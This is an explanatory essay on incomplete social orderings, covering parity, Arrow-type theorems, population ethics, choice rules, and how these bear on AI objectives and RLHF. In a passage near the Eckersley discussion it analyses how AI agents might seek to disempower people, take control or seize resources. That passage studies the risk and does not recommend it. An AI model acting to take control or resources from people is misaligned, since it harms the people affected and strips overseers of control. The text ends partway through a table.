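# How AI agents should act when the social evaluation ordering is incomplete

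## What does it mean for a social ordering to be incomplete?

A social evaluation ordering ranks outcomes by how good they are for everyone affected. Welfare economists use such orderings to compare tax systems and health budgets, and moral philosophers use them to compare whole populations. The standard theory of rational choice assumes that the ranking is complete: for any two outcomes, either one is better or the two are equally good. Many philosophers and economists doubt this. They think a gain in health for the old may be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a gain in schooling for the young. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen (2018) argues for allowing incomplete orderings in the theory of choice generally, and above all in social choice, the study of how to form collective judgements from many people's interests or views. Incompleteness matters in practice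 because anyone who acts on other people's behalf, which now includes AI systems, cannot follow an instruction to do what is best when no option is at least as good as all the others.

### The basic relation

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives the usual definitions of the other comparative relations using only "at least as good as". A is better than B when A is at least as good as B and B is not at least as good as A. A and B are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. In the remaining case, neither is at least as good as the other, and A and B are unranked.

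Three properties matter for what follows.

- Reflexivity: every outcome is at least as good as itself.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Completeness: for any outcomes A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A.

An incomplete ordering has the first two properties but lacks the third. It may still rank nearly every pair, since one unranked pair is enough to make it incomplete.

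Philosophers use different terms for the unranked case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), uses "incommensurable" for any pair in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good. It reserves "incomparable" for pairs with no positive value relation between them.

### The small-improvement test

How could anyone tell an unranked pair from a tie? Suppose a city can fund one of two programmes. Programme A extends a network of clinics and programme B adds preschool places. After careful study the council judges that neither is better. Now let A+ be programme A with one extra nurse, which makes it slightly better than A. If A and B were equally good, the following would hold:

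1. A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A.
2. A+ is at least as good as A, and A is not at least as good as A+.
3. A+ is at least as good as A, and A is at least as good as B, so by transitivity A+ is at least as good as B.
4. B cannot also be at least as good as A+. If it were, A would be at least as good as B and B at least as good as A+, which would make A at least as good as A+, against step 2.
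5. So A+ is better than B.

If the clinics and the preschools were equally good, adding one nurse would therefore make the clinics the better programme. If the council thinks one nurse would not do that, it has to give up the claim that A and B are equally good. It has already judged that neither is better, so there is a gap in its ordering. The argument is older than its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts that Duncan Luce published a version about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to value, using a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist.

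This argument depends on the council's judgements being right. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a version that doesn't rely on judgements about particular pairs. Suppose we can improve A a dollar at a time until it is better than B, and worsen it a dollar at a time until it is worse. Assume also that a single dollar can never take an option from worse than B to better than B. Then some version of A between the extremes, A*, is neither better nor worse than B. If A* and B were equally good, A* plus fifty cents would be better than B and A* minus fifty cents would be worse. Those two versions differ by one dollar, which contradicts the assumption, so A* and B are unranked. The assumption awkwardly resembles the premise of the paradox of the heap, that one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Chang acknowledges this and argues separately that vagueness does not explain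 the result.

### Four conditions that look alike

An official who picks A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and who would pay nothing to swap, might be in any of four positions.

| Condition | Status of "better", "worse" and "equally good" | Effect of a slight improvement to A |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | "Equally good" is true | A+ is better than B |
| Ignorance | One of the three is true, and the official does not know which | A+ may or may not be better, and the official may be unable to tell |
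| Vagueness | None of the three is definitely true | It may remain indefinite whether A+ is better |
| Gap | All three are false | A+ and B remain unranked |

Choices alone do not show which row applies. *Optimization and Maximization*, Gray's lecture slides on Sen's work, describes a person who regards saving a life and winning a large sum as unranked. An economist who watches that person choose one will wrongly record a preference. The small-improvement test rules out equality, but telling the other three conditions apart takes argument, and philosophers still disagree about it.

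On the epistemic view, A and B do have a ranking in hard cases, but people fail to see it. The view fits the fact that hard cases tend to involve very different goods, which people compare least reliably. Chang replies with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. This person knows everything relevant and has authority over which tastes better to her, yet she may judge that neither does, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. Chang concedes that a sceptic could accept this about drinks and still hold the epistemic view about which of two distribution schemes is more just, where nobody has that kind of authority. Nobody has it over social orderings either, so for them her case rests on a different example, in which an appointments committee studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more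 talent. She counts the conclusion as positive evidence. She also asks why careful judges should go wrong so systematically, which is a fair challenge, though careful judges can all miss the same thing.

The vagueness reading treats "better" like "bald". Some men are borderline bald, and counting their hairs won't settle whether they are bald. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than B, even though on every way of making "better" precise, A is either better than B, worse than B or equally good. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the small improvement test cannot distinguish this kind of indeterminacy from a real gap. Dorr and colleagues go further and defend completeness as part of the logic of comparative words. They hold that when people say two comedians are neither funnier than each other nor equally funny, they mean that none of the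 three relations *definitely* holds. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" supports their view, because it sounds valid but would fail for any unranked pair of papers. It also seems obvious that a good career is better than one that is not good. But if a chain of unranked pairs links good careers to bad ones, then some pair in the chain contains a good career and one that is not good, and the good one is not better.

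Chang replies that borderline cases and hard cases call for different responses. Anyone may settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation, and no substantive question remains. Stipulating that the clinics are better than the preschools does not answer the real question. Dorr and colleagues doubt that the contrast is as sharp as she claims. Their linguistic evidence is strong evidence about the English word "better". It has less force against using incomplete relations in decision-making, because they accept that people can stipulate a relation with gaps, as logicians do when they use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails".

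Chang holds that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par", a fourth positive relation alongside better, worse and equally good. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they are not equally creative either. Now imagine a sequence of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, where each is slightly worse than the last in a single respect, until one is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that sculptor. If one small step cannot destroy comparability, he is comparable with every sculptor in the sequence, including Michelangelo. Chang wants to protect justified choice, which she thinks requires the alternatives to be comparable. By the definitions above, options on a par are unranked, since neither is at least as good as the other. Chang and those who call such options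 incomparable disagree about what kind of gap in the ordering this is.

A gap in the ordering may also be provisional. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points out that people may have to choose whether or not they have finished judging. In Gray's summary of his distinction, incompleteness is tentative when the evaluator has not yet definitively compared the options, and assertive when she denies that they can be compared. A council's incompleteness is tentative if it has read only half the reports, and assertive if it has read them all and concludes that no ranking exists. More study may help in the first case but would be wasted in the second. In either case, the council may have to vote now and settle for a maximal option, meaning one that no available option is ranked above. Because tentative incompleteness reflects an unfinished evaluation, the outcomes themselves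 may still have a complete ordering.

### Completions and sets of utility functions

A completion of an incomplete ordering is a complete ordering that keeps all the original rankings and fills the gaps. Economists often describe an incomplete ordering with a set of utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a number. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) defines this multi-utility representation as one in which x is at least as good as y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every function u in the set. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests reading it as unanimity among a family of complete rankings.

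Suppose two functions represent the city's problem. The function u₁ gives more weight to health, and u₂ gives more weight to schooling. Programme C is a weaker third option.

| Programme | u₁ | u₂ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7.5 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Both functions rank A+ above A and C last, so those rankings stand. They rank A and B differently, and they still rank A+ and B differently, which is the pattern we look for in the small-improvement test. With u₁ held fixed, A would need to gain five points on u₂ to rank above B.

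The ordering has five completions. Each keeps A+ above A and C at the bottom, and B may go above A+, level with it, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. Taken alone, u₁ puts B below A, and u₂ puts B at the top. Averaging the two functions puts B between A+ and A, so the extra nurse is enough to move A from below B to above it. Anyone who fills a gap by fixing a weight between health and schooling commits to verdicts like this.

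*Partial representations of orderings* (2024) cites a result of Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that every reflexive and transitive relation has a representation of this kind. To construct one, for each outcome z, let u_z(x) be 1 if x is at least as good as z, and 0 otherwise. If x is at least as good as y, then x scores 1 on every function where y does, by transitivity. Conversely, if x scores at least as high as y on every function, then x scores 1 on u_y, because y does by reflexivity. So x is at least as good as y. These functions need not correspond to anyone's welfare or to any moral theory.

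The mathematics doesn't show why an ordering has a gap. Nau, in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, lists three reasons to drop completeness: an analyst may have only partial information about someone's preferences, the person may have limited powers of discrimination, or several decision makers may disagree. A set of functions can represent any of these. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, likewise separate methods that treat gaps as intrinsic from methods that keep every model consistent with limited data and report only what all those models agree on. Gaps that result from limited data can close as more data come in.

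### Gaps in goodness and gaps in preference

A gap in a social ordering concerns what is good. An agent's preferences, which concern what it would choose, can also have gaps. An agent has a preferential gap between two options when it prefers neither and would still prefer neither if one of them were slightly improved.

Cailloux and Destercke define a preference as an attraction that stays stable over time and across irrelevant changes of presentation, and they argue that people often have no such preference. In one experiment they describe, 104 people chose between a programme that would clean a polluted beach completely for $750,000 a year and one that would clean it partially for $250,000. The full clean-up was chosen by 48% of them. Another 170 people were asked what value would make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 12% gave answers that favoured the full clean-up. The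 result suggests that many of these people had no settled preference, but it doesn't show which programme would have been better for the town.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes Wlodek Rabinowicz's proposed link between gaps in preferences and gaps in goodness. On his account, A is better than B when reason requires preferring A, and the two are on a par when reason permits preferring either one. An agent that prefers A to B when they are on a par makes no mistake and has no gap in its preferences, but the gap in goodness remains. Dorr and colleagues reject this analysis because reason might require an agent either to prefer A or to be indifferent, without requiring one of these in particular. Rabinowicz's account would then imply that A is at least as good as B, and B is not at least as good as A, but A is not better than B.

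Whether or not that analysis holds, an AI system may have either kind of gap without the other. A system that gives every outcome a single score ranks every pair, including pairs that the social ordering leaves unranked. Common training methods encourage this. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) observes that people who supply preference data for aligning AI generally have to favour one of two answers, with no option to call them incomparable. Some measures of completeness also fail to detect incomparability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scores a model's completeness by the probability that it chooses an option from the menu it was offered, so a model that always names A or B gets a perfect score whether or not A and B are ranked.

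An agent's preferences can also be incomplete by design. Some researchers want agents that lack any preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. Such an agent would lack that preference even where one outcome was plainly better for the people affected.

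## Why would a social ordering leave outcomes unranked?

Most public decisions help some people at the expense of others. To rank their outcomes, a social ordering needs some way of weighing one person's gain against another's loss. The Pareto ranking, the most cautious ordering in economics, has none. It ranks x at least as good as y exactly when x is at least as good for every person. If new clinics would help thousands of patients but one child would lose her preschool place, the Pareto ranking leaves the clinics and the preschools unranked, however much the patients gain.

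Economists call this an intersection ordering, because it keeps only the rankings that all the individual orderings share. Its multi-utility representation has one utility function for each person. As the number of people grows, fewer rankings remain. If ten people each ranked two options by tossing a coin, the chance that all ten agreed would be 1 in 512. People's real interests agree far more often than coin tosses do, but in a city of a million people almost any policy leaves somebody worse off.

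### Comparing people's welfare roughly

Utilitarians avoid these gaps by adding up everyone's welfare, but the sum requires an exact rate of exchange between one person's welfare and another's. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had studied only the two extremes, in which welfare is either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. Many intermediate degrees are possible. Someone who judges that total welfare fell when Rome burned, even if Nero enjoyed the spectacle, has to compare Nero's welfare with that of other Romans, but she doesn't need to know exactly how many units of a Roman's suffering offset one unit of Nero's pleasure.

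Suppose policy x gives two people welfare levels of 6 and 2, while policy y gives them 3 and 4. If one unit of the second person's welfare is worth w units of the first person's, the total is 6 + 2w for x and 3 + 4w for y.

| Value of w | Total for x | Total for y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 1.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 |

Policy x has the higher total whenever w is below 1.5. If the most we can defend is that w lies between 0.5 and 2, x has the higher total for some admissible values and y for others, so the policies are unranked. If we can narrow the range to between 0.5 and 1.4, x has the higher total for every admissible value, so x is better. With the wider range, raising the first person's welfare under x from 6 to 6.2 leaves the policies unranked, as the small-improvement test predicts. That person's welfare would have to reach 7 before x ranked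 above y.

On this approach, incompleteness is a matter of degree. If w can take any positive value, the ordering reduces to the Pareto ranking, and if w has a single value, the ordering is complete. Even with a wide range for w, the ordering ranks two options when one person gains far more than the other loses. If x had given the first person 60 instead of 6, it would be better for every value of w up to 28.5.

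The weak point of using a range is that anyone who doubts there is an exact rate of exchange has to explain why the range should end at exactly 2 and not 2.1. Research could close this gap, like others, only if w has a true value that nobody yet knows.

### Arrow's theorem without completeness

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is the classic argument that no procedure can get more out of people's rankings without comparing their welfare. It concerns procedures that derive a social ordering from individual preferences over alternatives, which could be anything from candidates to distributions of income (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014). Arrow imposed three conditions on such a procedure.

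- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y, and not on where they place other options. This is the independence condition.

With three or more options, the only procedures that meet these conditions and always yield a complete and transitive ordering are dictatorships, in which one person's strict preferences always become society's.

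Completeness seems the natural assumption to drop from Arrow's theorem. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark 1984) shows that if the social relation need only be reflexive and transitive, there must be an oligarchy, a group with two powers. If all its members prefer x to y, society ranks x above y. If even one member prefers x to y, society does not rank y at least as high as x. So when two members have opposite preferences over x and y, society leaves them unranked.

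1. Call a group decisive if society follows it whenever its members agree. Everyone together is decisive, so there is a smallest decisive group, G.
2. Suppose some members of G prefer x to y and the rest do not. By independence, we can place a third option, w, wherever we like in people's rankings without affecting society's ranking of x and y.
3. Let the members who prefer x to y put w between them, and let the rest of G put w below both. Let everyone outside G prefer w to y.
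4. All of G prefers x to w, so x is socially better than w. If y were at least as good as x, then y would also be better than w, by transitivity.
5. But only the rest of G prefers y to w, and everyone else prefers w to y. By a standard lemma from the proof of Arrow's theorem, a group that prevails against everyone else on one pair is decisive on every pair.
6. The rest of G would then be a decisive group smaller than G, which is impossible. So y is not at least as good as x.

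The theorem allows an oligarchy of any size, and an oligarchy of one is Arrow's dictator. If the procedure must treat people alike, the oligarchy has to include everyone, and with a slightly stronger unanimity condition, the Pareto ranking is the only procedure left. Weymark describes a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking many options. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) finds the same pattern for many kinds of relation besides preferences. Under fairly general conditions, the only available rules accept exactly what every member of some subgroup accepts.

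Dropping completeness avoids dictatorship, but also requiring equal treatment leads to the ranking with the most gaps. Weymark notes that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't change this unless we also compare strength between people. Sen's range of exchange rates avoids this result because it includes those comparisons.

### When individuals cannot rank their own options

Arrow and Weymark assume that each person has a complete ranking. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, allow gaps in both the individual rankings and the social one. They call someone a weak dictator if, whenever she prefers a to b, society either ranks a above b or leaves the two unranked. They prove that, with at least two people and at least three options, every procedure satisfying unanimity and independence has at least one weak dictator, provided that either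 all the options at the top of the social ordering are equally good or all the options at the bottom are.

That proviso is a substantial restriction, and the Pareto ranking can fail it. If two people have exactly opposite rankings, the Pareto ranking contains no comparisons at all, so neither its top options nor its bottom options are equally good. Weak dictatorship is objectionable when only a few people have that power, but the Pareto ranking gives it to everybody. Pini and colleagues also describe a strict form of majority rule that ranks a above b only if the people who prefer a outnumber those who prefer b and those who have no ranking between the two, combined. This rule has no weak dictators and still gives a transitive ordering, as long as people's rankings are similar enough in a particular technical sense.

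Requiring a complete social ranking makes the problem worse. Puppe and Tasnádi (2025), in *Aggregating Incomplete Lists*, require one on the ground that somebody eventually has to choose, and they find that even a dictatorship then violates independence. Suppose the dictator has no view about a, b and c, and the procedure fills in the order a, b, c. She then decides that c is better than a. Nobody's view of a and b, or of b and c, has changed, so by independence a must stay above b and b above c. By transitivity a stays above c, which contradicts the dictator's view. Their reason for requiring completeness is weaker than their result, though, because a person can choose an option without ranking it above the others.

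*The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2024) shows that ignoring one person's gaps in preference can produce cycles, even when everyone else agrees. The seemingly harmless principle at issue ranks x above y whenever all but one person prefers x and the remaining person has no preference between them. In Sakamoto's example, three people could each become a scholar, an artisan or an artist, with a success level of A+, A or A−. Each prefers more success within a career but cannot rank any position in one career against any position in another.

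| Allocation | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Who prefers it to the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scholar, A | Artisan, A+ | Artist, A− | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Scholar, A− | Artisan, A | Scholar, A+ | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | Artist, A+ | Artisan, A− | Scholar, A | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | Artist, A | Artist, A+ | Scholar, A− | 1 and 2 |
| 5 | Artist, A− | Artist, A | Artist, A+ | 2 and 3 |
| 6 | Scholar, A+ | Artist, A− | Artist, A | 1 and 3 (next is allocation 1) |

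At every step two people prefer the earlier allocation and the third has no preference. By the principle, each allocation is better than the next and the last is better than the first. To break the cycle, the social ordering must leave the two allocations unranked at some step. All six steps have the same form, so if the procedure treats people alike, there is no reason to do this at one step and not at the others. One person's inability to rank two careers can then block a change that everyone else wants. Sakamoto worries about incomplete social orderings for this reason, because he thinks they would rank almost nothing. But his principle counts only who gains and who loses. An ordering that also counted how much people gain could rank many of these changes, though it would require the interpersonal comparisons that Pareto principles were meant to avoid.

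### Populations of different sizes

The same cycle appears when people exist in some outcomes and not in others. Sakamoto recounts an example from Larry Temkin with three possible people and three outcomes, in which their welfare is (2, 1, –), (1, –, 2) and (–, 2, 1), where a dash means that the person never exists. Only one person exists in both outcomes of any pair. The first person is better off in the first outcome than in the second, the third person is better off in the second than in the third, and the second person is better off in the third than in the first. A principle that ranks each pair by the welfare of the person who exists in both therefore produces a cycle.

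Many people would rather not count population size when evaluating outcomes. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality: for a wide range of levels of lifetime welfare, adding a person at that level makes the world neither better nor worse. When economists estimate the value of road safety, they count the lives saved but not the descendants those people will have, who will probably outnumber them. The intuition of neutrality would justify leaving the descendants out.

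If the neutral range contains more than one level of wellbeing, adding a person within it must leave the worlds with and without her unranked rather than equally good. This follows from the small-improvement argument. A world with an extra person near the top of the range is better than the same world with her near the bottom, so they can't both be exactly as good as the world without her.

*Quasi-orderings and population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) developed orderings of this kind from a suggestion by Derek Parfit. It starts from a critical level, c, the welfare at which an extra life adds nothing to the value of the world. A population's value is found by subtracting c from each person's welfare and adding up the results. Any single choice of c has awkward results. As Sakamoto points out, if c is low, a vast population barely above it is better than a smaller, flourishing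 one. If c is high, a large population just below it is worse than a single person exactly at it.

A critical-range view uses a range of critical levels instead of choosing one. As *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* defines it, one population is at least as good as another if and only if its value is at least as great for every critical level c in the range. When two populations have the same size, c cancels out, so only populations of different sizes can be unranked. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga show in *The structure of critical sets* that, under plausible conditions, the critical levels must form an unbroken interval. Suppose adding a life at 2 or at 8 leaves the worlds unranked. Then adding one at 5 must do so too. If it were an improvement or made no difference to the value, adding a life at 8 would be an improvement, and if it made things worse, so would adding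 a life at 2.

Now let the range run from 0 to 10. Suppose a change adds a person at welfare level 5 and lowers an existing person's welfare by 3. The value of the world changes by (5 − c) − 3, or 2 − c.

- At c = 0, the change improves the world by 2.
- At c = 2, it makes no difference.
- At c = 10, it makes the world worse by 8.

The two outcomes are unranked. The loss of 3 alone would have made the world worse. Adding the new person was supposed to be neutral, yet the loss and the addition together do not make the world worse.

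Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy". Adding a single life at 5 can cancel any loss or gain of less than 5 to existing people, and adding a thousand such lives can cancel losses of nearly 5,000. Broome expected global warming to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of the population by even more. On a critical-range view, that change could leave the warmer and cooler worlds unranked despite the deaths. The intuition of neutrality was attractive because it let us set population effects aside and condemn the killing, but we can't do that if the two worlds are unranked. Broome concludes that the intuition is false as a claim about goodness.

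Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, replies that greediness is acceptable. He attributes the gaps in the ordering to the fact that reason permits different preferences about whether to add a person. If someone may reasonably prefer the world with the new life, it is not so strange that she may still prefer it when it comes with a modest loss. Qizilbash, in *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, likewise defends the view that the two worlds are on a par. These replies are more convincing for one life and a small loss than for millions of deaths, because adding more lives increases the size of the losses that the ordering can no longer count as making things worse.

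A different ordering could limit how much loss new lives can cancel, but it would give up much of the neutrality of adding people. *Population ethics with thresholds* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2025) proposes that one population is at least as good as another when its value, measured from a single critical level, exceeds the other's by at least a margin that depends on the difference in their sizes. Our range from 0 to 10 is equivalent to a critical level of 5 with a margin of 5 for each extra person. If the margin stayed at 5 however many people we added, new lives could never cancel more than a fixed amount of loss. But then adding six people at level 6 would be an improvement, and large additions would hardly ever be neutral.

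In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Bader argues that utilitarians who value happiness because it makes the world better treat people as containers for it. On his view, welfare matters because it is good for someone, and existing is neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, because the two are not comparable for her. He therefore thinks utilitarianism can only compare populations of the same size. Taken alone, that ordering leaves every change in numbers unranked, even the addition of a life of unrelieved suffering, which most people who share the intuition of neutrality think is plainly bad. It is also greedier than any critical range, since adding one person leaves the outcomes unranked however much others lose.

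Some philosophers think that these gaps cannot exist, because of how they behave under risk. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social …* (2024) uses axioms about gambles to derive views with a set of critical levels, but finds that adding one more axiom, Negative Dominance, reduces the set to a single level, which removes the gaps.

### From impossibility theorems to AI objectives

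The argument that AI systems should have incomplete objectives for these reasons goes back to the computer scientist Peter Eckersley. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) starts from results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, each showing that no complete ordering of populations satisfies a short list of conditions that most people find compelling. Eckersley infers that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as allocating medical resources, should not maximise a single objective function. He thinks learning the function from human feedback doesn't help, because the people giving the feedback have the same conflicting intuitions, and a system that ends up with a complete ordering must still violate one of the conditions.

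One of Arrhenius's theorems uses four conditions. To see the conflict, take four populations.

- Q has 100 people at level 100.
- Q+ has the same 100 people at 101, and another 10,000 at level 1.
- E has 10,100 people, all at level 2.
- F has 10,100 people, all at level 3.

| Condition | What it requires here | With critical levels from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance addition: adding lives worth living while making everyone else better off doesn't make things worse | Q+ is not worse than Q | Unranked |
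| Inequality aversion: enough modest gains to the worst off can justify losses to the best off | E is at least as good as Q+ | E is better |
| Egalitarian dominance: if two populations have the same size and the first is perfectly equal, it is better if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second | F is better than E | F is better |
| Quality: some population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of people with very low positive welfare | Q is at least as good as F | Unranked |

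In a complete ordering, if Q+ is not worse than Q, then Q+ is at least as good as Q. F is then better than E, E is at least as good as Q+, and Q+ is at least as good as Q. So F is better than Q, which violates the quality condition.

Eckersley proposes reading such a theorem as evidence of gaps. He then proves that at least two of the required comparisons must be gaps to break a cycle of this kind. Suppose only Q and Q+ were unranked. Q would be at least as good as F, F better than E, and E at least as good as Q+. By transitivity, Q would be better than Q+, so they would be ranked after all. The same reasoning applies wherever we put a single gap. The critical range from 0 to 10 has exactly two gaps. Arrhenius had considered using gaps to avoid the cycle, but with many more than Eckersley found necessary.

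His second theorem is for a system that assigns probabilities to complete orderings, and so might assign a 70% probability to A being better than B. Every complete ordering violates at least one condition in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 1. In a cycle of four conditions, at least one has a 25% or higher probability of being violated. For a cycle of n + 1 conditions, the limit is 1/(n + 1). Further learning cannot bring all the probabilities below this limit, as long as the system's judgements correspond to probabilities over consistent orderings.

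A partial order satisfies some of the paradox's conditions but not others. Dominance addition requires only that Q+ not be worse than Q, the small flourishing population, so leaving them unranked satisfies it completely. The quality condition requires Q to be at least as good as F, the huge population of poor lives. Leaving those two unranked avoids placing F above Q but doesn't meet the requirement, so Eckersley is generous in counting it as "uncertainly" satisfied. An agent choosing among Q, Q+ and F could rule out Q+, because F is better, but would then have no guidance between Q and F. It might well bring about F, which the quality condition was meant to rule out. Eckersley says the largest difficulty with partial orders is knowing how an agent should act when it meets such a pair. He lists options that include doing nothing, asking a human and choosing at random, and says none of them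 is ideal.

A partial order still has an advantage over a complete one, which has to reject at least one condition outright. But if the conditions conflict because one of them is false, that condition should be rejected, and leaving outcomes unranked may only avoid a hard choice. Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any population of very happy people, so they don't need gaps in the ordering. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build such a view into a powerful system while there is so little agreement about it. This is a good reason for caution, but it rests on ignorance about which view is right, so it supports the probabilistic version of his proposal better than the claim that the outcomes themselves have no ranking.

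Eckersley conjectures that agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither conjecture, and the second has a problem. If an agent's ordering is the intersection of many objectives, and taking control would serve all of them, then taking control also ranks higher in the intersection. His exception covers part of this problem, but an agent might also gain by taking resources from people who threaten nothing.

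*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work in social choice on how current training methods combine conflicting judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. The usual method treats disagreement among people as noise around a shared truth. Under idealised conditions, it ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative.

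Suppose 60% of people rank three responses p, q, r, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them q, r, p. When each response is compared with one of the other two at random, p wins 60% of the time, q 70% and r 20%, so the reward model learns the complete ranking q, p, r. The Pareto ranking only places q above r, because that is the only comparison everyone agrees on. The model also places q above p, although most people prefer p. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda scores favour broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. That may be a sensible compromise, but the method builds it in without anyone having chosen it.

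This supports Eckersley's complaint that a single score hides conflicts, although most of the remedies in the survey differ from his. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains the model directly on pairwise preferences without reducing them to a score. The model still learns a definite pattern of behaviour, but Eckersley wanted some pairs marked as unranked, and this method marks none. He argued that when a person can't say which of two actions is better, designers shouldn't always read this as missing information or a near tie, because she may be torn between aims that she can't trade off. Preference data can't show this conflict if people must always pick one response.

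## Which options may an agent choose when none is best?

The usual advice is to choose an optimal option, meaning one at least as good as every other available option. When the ordering is incomplete, there may be no optimal option, but the agent still has to act. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, argues that a maximal option is enough. An option is maximal when no available option is better than it. Every optimal option is maximal, but the converse is false. If the clinics and the preschools are unranked and are the only options, both are maximal and neither is optimal.

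Sen imagines a man called Ashraf, who learns that a terrorist group plans to destroy the ancient city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. He can prevent only one of the two attacks. After thinking as hard as he can, he concludes that neither choice is at least as good as the other. This is his settled judgement, not a comparison he has yet to finish. Sen holds that Ashraf may reasonably prevent either attack, but may not choose an outcome that is worse than both, such as the destruction of the whole of Iraq.

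### Buridan's ass

In the old story, a donkey starves because it cannot decide which of two haystacks to eat. Sen supposes that the donkey cannot rank the haystacks. Most people who tell the story assume that it finds them equally good, but Sen thinks this version has little to teach, since both haystacks would then be optimal and the donkey could eat either without loss. If the donkey cannot rank them, no option is optimal, because none is at least as good as every other. Both haystacks are still maximal, because no option is better than either of them. Starving is not maximal, since each haystack is better. The donkey can therefore avoid starving if it accepts a maximal option rather than holding out for an optimal one.

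Sen also uses the story to argue that an agent may have to choose before its judgement is complete. One haystack probably was larger or tastier, and a longer look might have shown which. But advice to keep looking doesn't settle what the donkey should do if it has to eat now. Waiting is also an option, and it may be clearly worse than eating from either haystack, even while the haystacks remain unranked.

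Jitendranath, in *Optimization and Beyond*, rejects this reading. He argues that a donkey that considers how bad starving would be has a reason to rank the haystacks as equally good, so each is optimal and the story does not support maximality. This reply seems weak. Either haystack is better than starving, but that has no bearing on how the haystacks compare with each other. If they were equally good, adding a mouthful of hay to the left one would make it better than the right one, but a donkey that cannot compare clover with oats may not find it better.

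Jitendranath gives a better example, in which a doctor must decide whether to give a COVID-19 patient chloroquine, a drug with unproven benefits that may harm the heart. He argues that the doctor should investigate further and not treat giving the drug and withholding it as equally good. Sen can accept both points. Maximality doesn't imply that unranked options are equally good, and a doctor who investigates further must still prescribe or withhold the drug today.

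### Four rules of choice

A choice function C takes a menu S (the set of available options) and returns C(S), the subset of options from which the agent may choose. Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) defines three such functions using only the relation "at least as good as". The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed another, E-admissibility, which requires a set of utility functions.

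- **Optimality:** x is in C(S) if and only if x is at least as good as every option in S.
- **Maximality:** x is in C(S) if and only if no option in S is better than x.
- **E-admissibility:** x is in C(S) if and only if x scores at least as high as every option in S under at least one admissible weighting of the utility functions.
- **Strong maximality:** x is in C(S) if and only if no option in S is better than x, or better than anything that a chain of equally good options in S connects to x.

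Levi designed E-admissibility for agents who cannot settle on a single probability for each event. He called his version for agents who cannot settle on a single weighting of values V-admissibility, and it works the same way. Strong maximality gives the same results as maximality whenever the ordering is transitive, because anything better than one of two equally good options is then better than the other.

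Suppose a city can spend its whole budget on clinics (x), spend it all on preschools (y), or split it between them (z), which wastes some money on administration. One utility function, u₁, gives x, y and z scores of 10, 0 and 4. The other, u₂, gives them 0, 10 and 4. Any weighting gives u₁ a weight of w and u₂ a weight of 1 − w.

| Weight on u₁ | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
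| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

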